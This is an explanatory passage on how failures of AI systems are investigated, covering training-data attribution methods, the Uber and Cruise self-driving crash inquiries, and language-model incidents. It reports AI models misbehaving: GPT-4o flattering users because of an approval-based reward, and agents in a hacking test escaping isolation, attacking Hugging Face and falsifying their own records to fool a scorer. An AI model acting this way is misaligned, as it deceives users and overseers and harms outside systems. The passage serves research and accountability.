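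An investigator can check such a verdict by restarting the agent just before the suspected step, with the mistake corrected, and seeing how often it now succeeds. Nobody could restart the Washington flight from the moment before the blocked radio call. If no step is suspected, the investigator can restart from the middle of the run to see whether failure is already likely there, then repeat this within the half where it became likely. For a run of 100 steps, this search takes seven restart points, or 350 runs at 50 runs from each, compared with 5,000 for testing every step. The search can mislead if the agent got into trouble, recovered and failed again later, and two thirds of the web and file runs contained at least two failures. Restarting also requires a copy of the files as they stood at that step, and a stand-in for any outside service that has changed since.

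## Can a failure be traced back to the training data?

Investigators can sometimes trace a failure to a group of training examples, but rarely to a single one. The most direct method is a but-for test, in which they retrain the model without the suspect examples and see whether the failure disappears.

This test is practical for a formula with twenty weights but not for a large network. If a network takes one day to train on 100,000 loan records, removing each record in turn and retraining would take 274 years of computing, and longer if the engineers repeated each run with several random seeds. Researchers can run the test on small language models. *STRIDE* (2026) describes using 256 subsets of the training data to measure true effects in models of up to 1.38 billion parameters. For most larger models, even one extra full training run costs too much for a routine inquiry, so investigators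 estimate what retraining would show.

### Estimating the effect of one example

The best-known estimate is the influence function, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted to modern machine learning. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average penalty over n examples:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓⱼ(θ)

Here ℓⱼ is the penalty on example j. At the minimum, the slope of J is zero. Removing example i takes (1/n)ℓᵢ out of the sum, so the slope at the old parameters becomes −(1/n)gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of that example's penalty (its slope with respect to each parameter). The parameters then have to move until the slope is zero again. If they move by Δ, the slope changes by about HΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes its curvature. Setting HΔ − (1/n)gᵢ to zero gives

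Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹gᵢ

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of an output, such as our applicant's score, estimates how much that output would change.

The simplest case is a model with one parameter, θ, that fits the mean of 2, 4, 4 and 10. The penalty for each number x is ½(θ − x)², and the average penalty is lowest at θ = 5. The gradient for the number 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change θ by ¼ × 1 × (−5) = −1.25. Retraining without the 10 gives θ = (2 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3.33, a change of −1.67.

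| Number removed | True change in the estimate | Change according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| One of the 4s | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | −1.67 | −1.25 |

The formula's estimate is a quarter too low each time because it uses the curvature of all four examples when only three remain, but it still ranks the numbers correctly. With 1,000 numbers, the error would be 0.1 percent for removing one and 50 percent for removing half.

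Koh and Liang tested the formula on logistic regression, the type of model behind the bank's original formula. They trained it on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, then removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn and retrained. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

### Why the gap grows in deep networks

The derivation assumes that there is one best set of parameters and that training has reached it. But a deep network usually has many sets that fit the data about equally well, and engineers often stop training before it reaches any minimum. The curvature matrix is also too large to compute, with 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, so every practical method approximates it.

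In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the estimates with the results of actual retraining. In a small network that classified flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 when trained with a penalty on large parameters and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On a very large set of photographs, even the retraining results were noisy, so it was hard to tell what the right answer was.

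Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, defend influence functions by arguing that they give "accurate answers to a different question". In five networks trained on digit images, the estimates had almost no rank correlation with the results of retraining from scratch (−0.08 to 0.12). They agreed much better (0.52 to 0.99) with the results of a procedure that starts from the trained model and weakens its fit to one example while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to their original values. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, interprets influence functions the same way.

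The but-for test concerns the model that the bank would have had if a particular loan had never been in its records. According to Bae and colleagues, the influence function instead estimates how the existing model would change if engineers partly undid what it learned from that loan. This can be a good way to find mislabelled records, but it does not establish that the failure would not have happened without them.

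Because training is random, there is also no single model that the bank would have had without a given example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the range of models that training could produce with and without the example. Removing it may barely change the average result but make results vary much more from run to run. The paper also shows that influence functions can be derived as an approximation to long training without assuming a single minimum, which may explain why the method often works better than its original derivation would suggest. In practice, its scores are still unstable. According to *f-INE* (2025), scores from several common methods vary substantially when engineers merely shuffle the training data.

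Another criticism is that influence methods can miss rare examples, which are often the ones an investigator is looking for. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mixed 20 harmful examples into harmless training data and tested whether each method could find the source of the model's harmful answers. When half the data was harmful, three influence methods identified a harmful example as the most influential in 82.5 to 95 percent of cases. When only 8 percent was harmful, they did so in 0.1 to 21.2 percent. A simpler method, which looks for training examples that produce similar activations to the harmful answer, was right at least 96 percent of the time.

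### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Most tests of attribution plant a fault in the data, but Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied one that arose by itself. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 language model. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released its training data and intermediate versions. The model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied in 95 percent of attempts when the same request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". An earlier version had refused both requests every time.

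Between the two versions, the developer had trained the model on about 378,000 preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the accepted one. To find the pairs responsible, the researchers took 150 harmful requests that only the later version obeyed, and it did so only when a formatting instruction was attached. They fed both versions' responses through the earlier version and recorded the difference in its activations. The average of these differences, called a probe, represented the change in behaviour.

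They then calculated the same kind of difference between the accepted and rejected responses in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with the probe's direction. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or insulting request and the rejected one refused.

A high rank does not by itself show that a pair caused the harmful responses, so the researchers changed the data and repeated the preference training from the earlier version of the model. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8 percent of the data, reduced the harmful response rate by 63 percent on 120 real user prompts. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78 percent, with a small loss in mathematics performance. The larger reduction does not show that the pairs caused more of the harm than the removal test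 indicated, because swapping the labels also trains the model to prefer the better responses.

Goodfire compared the probe's ranking of the pairs with rankings from a language model that judged how toxic each response was and from a gradient-based method. The probe did best of the three when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when they removed the smallest number tested. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the full dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model.

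The investigation also pointed to possible causes in how the data was made. Twenty language models had written the responses, and GPT-4o had graded them against a rubric to choose the accepted one. Removing every pair with a response from four of the twenty models reduced the harmful behaviour by 84 percent. That change was much less targeted, since any four models would appear in more than a third of pairs if all twenty had contributed equally. Each ranking method also picked a different four, so the evidence against any particular model is weak. The grading could be the root cause if it gave a harmful answer credit for meeting a word limit that a refusal did not meet. Engineers could test this by grading the responses again with a different rubric and retraining.

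### When many examples teach the same thing

Large datasets contain a lot of repetition, which makes attribution harder. If fifty documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that it was known which documents had taught each one. A popular method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10 percent when it appeared in fifty. The share found by a more elaborate method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent.

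They traced part of the problem to the usual training penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so a token the model predicts with 99 percent confidence gets only a hundredth of the weight it would have without that factor. Once the model has learned a fact well, the words it learned the fact from add almost nothing to the score. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

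Yu and colleagues also checked the change in penalty by retraining on a separate set of facts. When they removed the documents TRAK ranked highest, accuracy on those facts fell by 8 percent with the old score and 40 percent with the new one.

A model may still reproduce a fact when every obvious source for it has been removed from the training data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia with some sentences removed. They removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on well-documented facts fell only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 percent. A model may infer a fact from related ones or guess the most common answer.

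They then looked only at facts that the model lost when they removed the sentences. Among the ten sentences that an influence method ranked highest for each fact, at best 26 percent mentioned both halves of the fact. Results for grammar ranged from 30 to 86 percent, depending on the rule. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame".

The same problem appears with harmful behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful. They retrained it 12 times for each change to the data. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 percent. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent,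 because the remaining examples were more harmful on average.

The scores were informative, but no small set of examples was responsible for the harm. A random 5 percent of the bad advice was enough to make the model about as harmful as the full set did. The most influential examples also differed between models, so an investigator cannot safely use one model's list to explain another model's failure.

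### Scores for a million examples

Computing power limits the scoring much less than it used to. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous limit of 300 million. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed all 939,343 examples in a training set in about an hour on eight high-end chips. To simplify the calculation, they left out the curvature matrix and used only the last four blocks of layers.

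They tested the method on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code. For each model, they compared the gradients of the training examples with those of its harmful answers on other subjects. In one model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5 percent of the time. In another, the figure was only 60.4 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

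Reddy and colleagues also removed the 20 percent of the large training set that matched unsafe answers most closely. Models trained on the rest were up to 22 percent less vulnerable to one type of attack. Much of the removed material looked harmless, including arithmetic stories and records of software tools failing, so a person reviewing the data would probably have kept it.

No method is best for every purpose. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best method varied by task. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that, as with feature attribution, someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a company in a copyright dispute would benefit from a method that gives the claimant's books low scores. Investigators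 can guard against this by choosing their method before they see the results, and by retraining the model where they can afford to.

### Causes that are not in the examples

Attribution ranks the examples in a dataset, so it can miss causes that lie elsewhere. The racially biased health-care algorithm was flawed because it was built to predict costs instead of illness, and an investigator could have ranked every record behind it without discovering this. Attribution can also miss gaps in the data. If the bank's records include almost no freelancers, the ranking will not reveal the shortage. The formula can estimate the effect of adding an example, but only after someone has thought of that example.

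Reinforcement learning creates a different difficulty, because the model generates much of its own training data. Suppose the bank's agent skips a tax return early in training and happens to earn a reward. It then skips returns more often, makes mistakes, and learns from the penalties to open nearly all of them. If an engineer deletes the early reward but replays the rest of the log, those penalties remain, so the reward appears only to have encouraged skipping. But if the agent were retrained without the reward, it might skip too rarely to be penalised, and so might never learn to stop. In that case, the early reward would have reduced skipping overall.

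*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that replaying recorded data cannot, in general, recover the true effect, and gives an example in which the replayed estimate and the true effect have opposite signs. There is an exception when the model affects later data only through its choice of actions, the developer knows the probability of each choice, and the log includes the kinds of actions that the changed model would have taken.

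Harmful behaviour can arise during reinforcement learning. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a smaller version of OLMo 2 that was given the same harmful request many times. Before reinforcement learning, it refused in all 50,000 attempts; afterwards, it complied about once in 100. The researchers detected the change early by exaggerating the difference in token probabilities between the original model and the partly trained one. After 5 percent of the training, the exaggerated model complied once in 25 attempts, while the ordinary one still always refused. This method shows when the behaviour begins to develop, but not which training episodes produced it.

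Outsiders usually cannot trace a failure back to the training data, because they need the data and the model's weights, and ideally earlier versions of the model. OpenAI has reviewed its own training runs after unwanted behaviour, but outsiders cannot repeat such a review without the same access.

### Which lesson taught the officer to skip attachments?

Nobody can retrain the loan officer without one of his lessons, or list everything that has shaped his habits. He may blame a training course, but people are often wrong about what influenced them. The closest human equivalent of a retraining test is to randomly assign new officers to two versions of the course and count how many in each group skip attachments. That could show whether the course tends to cause the mistake, but not whether it caused this officer's mistake.

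Accident investigators have the same problem when training leaves something out. The NTSB could establish that the FAA had left two earlier collisions out of its controller training, but it could not test whether better training would have changed what the Washington controllers did that evening.

Repetition makes the source of a human error hard to trace too. If the officer heard from his instructor, his manager and three colleagues that the income box is all that matters, removing any one of those conversations would probably have changed nothing. With a model, the bank can at least remove all the similar examples together and retrain.

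The bank can often correct the mistake without finding its source, by telling the officer that freelance income counts or by training the model on more loans to freelancers. Finding the source is still useful because it may have caused other mistakes. If a mislabelled batch of loans led the model to underrate freelancers, the bank should check the rest of that batch.

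## What have investigations of self-driving crashes found?

Investigators of self-driving crashes have often established what the car did and when, to within a tenth of a second. They have traced most of the car's behaviour to rules that engineers wrote and decisions that companies made. They have explained much less about why the learned parts of the software, such as those that recognise pedestrians, went wrong. Driving suits a comparison with human error because people and learned systems do the same task on the same roads, and the same agencies investigate both.

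### The 94 percent figure

After an ordinary crash, police usually decide who was at fault from statements, physical evidence and any video. In October 2023, a Nissan driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. Police cited both for traffic violations and judged the driver "most at fault", according to reports that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator.

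National statistics simplify further. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, sent researchers to investigate a sample of 5,470 crashes at the scene between 2005 and 2007. They gave each crash a single "critical reason", which they assigned to a driver, a vehicle or the environment. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) is the main source for the often quoted finding that the critical reason was assigned to drivers in 94 percent of crashes.

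Drivers were not necessarily the only cause of those crashes. Streetsblog USA's *The 94 Solution* (2020) criticises officials who use the figure to suggest they were, and quotes NHTSA's warning that the critical reason is often just the last failure before the crash. The agency did not intend the critical reason to be interpreted as "the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault.

Suppose investigators assign the critical reason to drivers in 94 of 100 crashes, but better street lighting would have prevented 30 of those 94. Poor lighting is then a but-for cause of at least 30 crashes, even though investigators can assign the critical reason to the environment in no more than six. The figure also can't show how many crashes self-driving cars would prevent, because the software may make mistakes that people would not. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB linked the large majority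 of road deaths to human error, then discussed a death in which software had been driving.

### Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports from the software's records that radar detected the woman first, and that later classifications of her were based on lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

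| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
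| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The changing labels mattered because whenever the software relabelled an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. With only the latest position, it could not calculate the object's speed. It assumed that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

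The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres a second) and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the woman. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so stopping would have taken at least

v²/2a = 19.3²/(2 × 7) = 26.6 metres

Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, in case of a false alarm. The car did not warn the operator when this delay began. If the car still could not avoid the collision after that second, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

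Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to roughly 35, because another rule let the braking build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, immediate braking would have reduced the speed to about 23 mph. The larger failure was that the software could not predict the woman's path in the preceding four seconds.

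Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This suggests the new version was safer in this situation, but it does not show which change was responsible, because Uber had changed the tracking, path prediction and emergency braking.

### Logs, engineers and interviews

The NTSB combined several kinds of evidence.

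| Evidence | What it established |
|---|---|
| The car's logs | The labels, predicted paths and speeds, and when the operator took the wheel |
| Video of the operator and records from streaming services | Where she was looking, and that a television show was playing on her account |
| Uber's engineers and documents | How relabelling affected tracking, and why the car delayed braking |
| Interviews with staff | That operators often met people crossing away from crosswalks, and that supervisors rarely reviewed the videos |
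| Tests at the scene | That an attentive driver could have seen the woman in time |

The operator's account was the least reliable evidence. She told investigators that she had been watching the tablet that displayed information about the self-driving system. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she also said that neither of her phones had been in use before the crash. But the tablet had recorded no interaction around that time, and the show had been streaming throughout the trip. The video showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last such glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds.

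Recordings could also mislead. NTSB investigators found the road much better lit than it looked in the footage from the front of the car, which made the crash seem unavoidable because the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. The investigators were there four nights later when police placed an officer with a bicycle and similar dark clothing at the scene, and a colleague in the car could see the officer from 637 feet away. They concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

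The evidence about the software came largely from Uber. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that examined the self-driving system: an NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff for the project and a technical adviser from Volvo. The NTSB checked Uber's data on the car's movement against Volvo's separate recorders and found them consistent. But Volvo's safety systems were switched off and recorded nothing about the pedestrian, so the sequence of labels depends on data from the company under investigation. That data was damaging to Uber, which is some reason to trust it.

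### Where the Board placed the cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the self-driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors it listed were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak. The NTSB's statement covers the software's errors only indirectly, through Uber's failure to manage their risks.

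The evidence against Uber was strong. Its test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, so it should have expected people to cross mid-block. The company had no safety division, and about five months before the crash it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. In the year before the crash it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

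Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre got broadly similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

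An attentive operator, Volvo's braking and a better prediction of the woman's path might each have prevented her death, and the Board could reasonably have put any of them first. It chose the operator, but in its report on the Washington midair collision it put the regulator's placement of the helicopter route ahead of the crew's errors. Under NASA's rule that root causes must be organisational, the operator's distraction would not qualify as one. The Board also recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system and that government bodies check companies' safety plans for testing.

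### What the Cruise car misjudged

In the San Francisco crash, the Nissan threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped for a moment, then drove another 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise released both reports in January 2024, with many details of the software blacked out.

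Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided the first impact. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. At night, drivers typically need 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard, and stopping from the taxi's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, so a driver would typically have needed at least 3.1 seconds. To avoid hitting her, the taxi would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane, but its software did not send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact.

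What followed was a sequence of software errors:

1. The taxi detected a collision and used its latest tracking data to work out which side had been hit. The woman was lying mostly out of view of the relevant lidar sensors, which could pick up only her raised leg.
2. The software wrongly concluded that the impact was on the taxi's side. That called for a less urgent response than a frontal impact, so the taxi tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.
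3. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop. A labelling error in its map meant that the software did not accept the position, so it drove on.
4. One rear wheel began turning at a different rate from the others. The software treated this as a vehicle malfunction and stopped the car.

The taxi stopped without having identified the person underneath it. Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. That is a fair standard for a careful driver, but not every human meets it, and the Nissan's driver fled.

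Exponent called the taxi's mistaking the collision for a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. The map error seems to meet the but-for test too, because with a correct map the taxi would apparently have accepted that it was already in a suitable place to stop. A deeper inquiry would have examined how Cruise tested its collision detector and checked its maps. Exponent's assignment excluded Cruise's safety systems and culture, and Quinn Emanuel's excluded the safety of Cruise's cars and operations, so neither firm could examine Cruise as the NTSB had examined Uber.

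### What Cruise left out

More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman before the company met officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel found that staff planned to play a 45-second video at these meetings and let it "speak for itself". At three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Journalists saw only a shorter clip that ended before the taxi hit her.

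Some people had noticed signs of the dragging much earlier. A contractor at the scene saw and photographed a trail of blood that night, but senior managers did not learn of it promptly. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28 a.m. An engineer used other data to work out what had happened and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. Meanwhile, senior managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that had blamed the taxi for the whole crash.

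The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone. Its finding about what employees knew is well supported, because it rests largely on messages written at the time. Its finding about their intentions is weaker, because the firm was working for Cruise, interviewed none of the regulators, and could not confirm which video California's Department of Motor Vehicles had seen.

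The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff.

### Tesla and Waymo

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation were among the causes of two crashes involving Teslas on Autopilot, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. NHTSA, which can order recalls, later examined hundreds of Autopilot crashes. When it closed that investigation in April 2024, it linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes and concluded that Autopilot had done too little to keep drivers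 attentive. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

Waymo's taxis have no human driver to blame for a crash. In May 2025, the company recalled the software in about 1,200 of them after some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA closed its investigation that July, after Waymo had updated the software. A regulator can judge such a repair by whether the collisions stop, even if nobody can explain why the earlier software failed to avoid the barriers.

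### Did anyone explain the learned part?

The published findings on Uber and Cruise explain the written rules around the learned components much better than the components themselves. None of the NTSB's 19 findings on the Tempe crash gives a reason for the wrong labels. Elsewhere in its report, the Board says the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This helps explain why the software predicted her path wrongly, but not why it labelled her a vehicle, since the Board also says the software could identify pedestrians.

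The bicycle may have caused the software's error, or the software may have been trained on too few examples of people pushing bicycles. Engineers could have tested the first explanation by replaying the sensor data without the bicycle, and the second by retraining the model with more such examples.

Exponent had access to Cruise's data frame by frame, but the public version of its report leaves out much of what it learned about perception. Exponent found that the taxi's unsteady recognition of the pedestrian did not affect the decision to drive on. The collision system treated every object other than a vehicle as a person, so a correct label would have led to the same response. Cruise could therefore prevent a repeat of the dragging by correcting the collision detector and the map, without explaining why recognition was unsteady.

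The inquiries did not directly examine people's thought processes either. The NTSB knew where the Uber operator had been looking, but relied on general research about automation complacency to explain why she had stopped watching the road. Uber responded by putting a second person back in each car and installing cameras that alert operators who look away. Both measures could work even if that explanation was incomplete.

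Uber's change to the tracking rule has the same advantage. Software that keeps an object's earlier positions is more likely to predict where a person is going, even when the label is wrong. But the change does not show which other people the software mislabels, or why. Uber would have had to investigate the classifier itself to learn that.

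## What have investigations of language models and agents found?

Developers have traced some unwanted habits of language models to a particular reward in training, and some drops in quality to faults in the servers that run them. In the most serious incidents of 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems. Investigators have established much of what those agents did, but have only partly explained how training led to it.

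### Flattery and server faults

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version flattered users excessively and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company blamed a combination of changes to the model's training. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

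OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. That trial was a poor check on a reward built from users' approval, because a model that wins approval by flattery does well on both the trial and the reward. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

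In the summer of 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

| Symptom | Cause |
|---|---|
| Poorer answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
| Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips |
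| Odd choices of words | A software change exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes dropped the most probable token |

Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also affected different models and hardware at different rates, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations behind those complaints. The engineers found the faults by following up users' reports, and reproduced the compiler bug in a short test program.

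None of these faults changed the models' weights, so engineers could quickly and easily run a but-for test by sending the same request to a faulty server and a sound one. Restoring the old GPT-4o removed the flattery but could not show which of the training changes had caused it. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without each change in turn, and its post reports no such test.

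### A habit traced to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more successful search for a cause in training. In November 2025, staff noticed that ChatGPT had begun to use goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Some months later, they found that these metaphors were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen an optional "Nerdy" personality. Those responses made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

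OpenAI then compared answers from training that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. As training continued, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond the personality it came from. Later training probably reinforced it by reusing text that earlier models had written.

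The comparison of answers to the same task is good evidence that the reward favoured mentions of goblins. The evidence that the reward also caused these mentions to spread to other conversations is weaker, because it rests on two trends that rose together. Retraining the model without the reward would test this explanation. OpenAI has removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, and the company had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress the mentions.

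This was also an unusually easy habit to investigate, since a program can count goblins. Nobody can find flattery by searching for a word.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used their improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

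Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

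The investigators had agreed with the company on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, what reasoning they wrote, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. Cruise had set similar limits for the two firms that investigated its robotaxi crash.

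At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether the set was complete enough, they picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the original set held only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, alongside more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

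In the final set, the investigators could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent. They believe that these agents produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. This is reasonable, but one miss in 100 is also compatible with a true figure of about 95 percent. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. When they tested this method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

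The larger set added detail and also changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. They found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. Every case was a small and obvious trial, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not a person. More skilful falsification would have been harder to notice, so the investigators could not rule it out. OpenAI states in its own technical report, published the same day, that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts conflict unless those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received.

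The agents' records were plentiful, but the research model was unavailable. OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access after the attack, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out re-running the model under changed conditions, which might have helped distinguish one motive from another.

A commenter on the web forum LessWrong objects to the word "independent" in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, since OpenAI could refuse the investigators access next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

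### Relying on AI analysts

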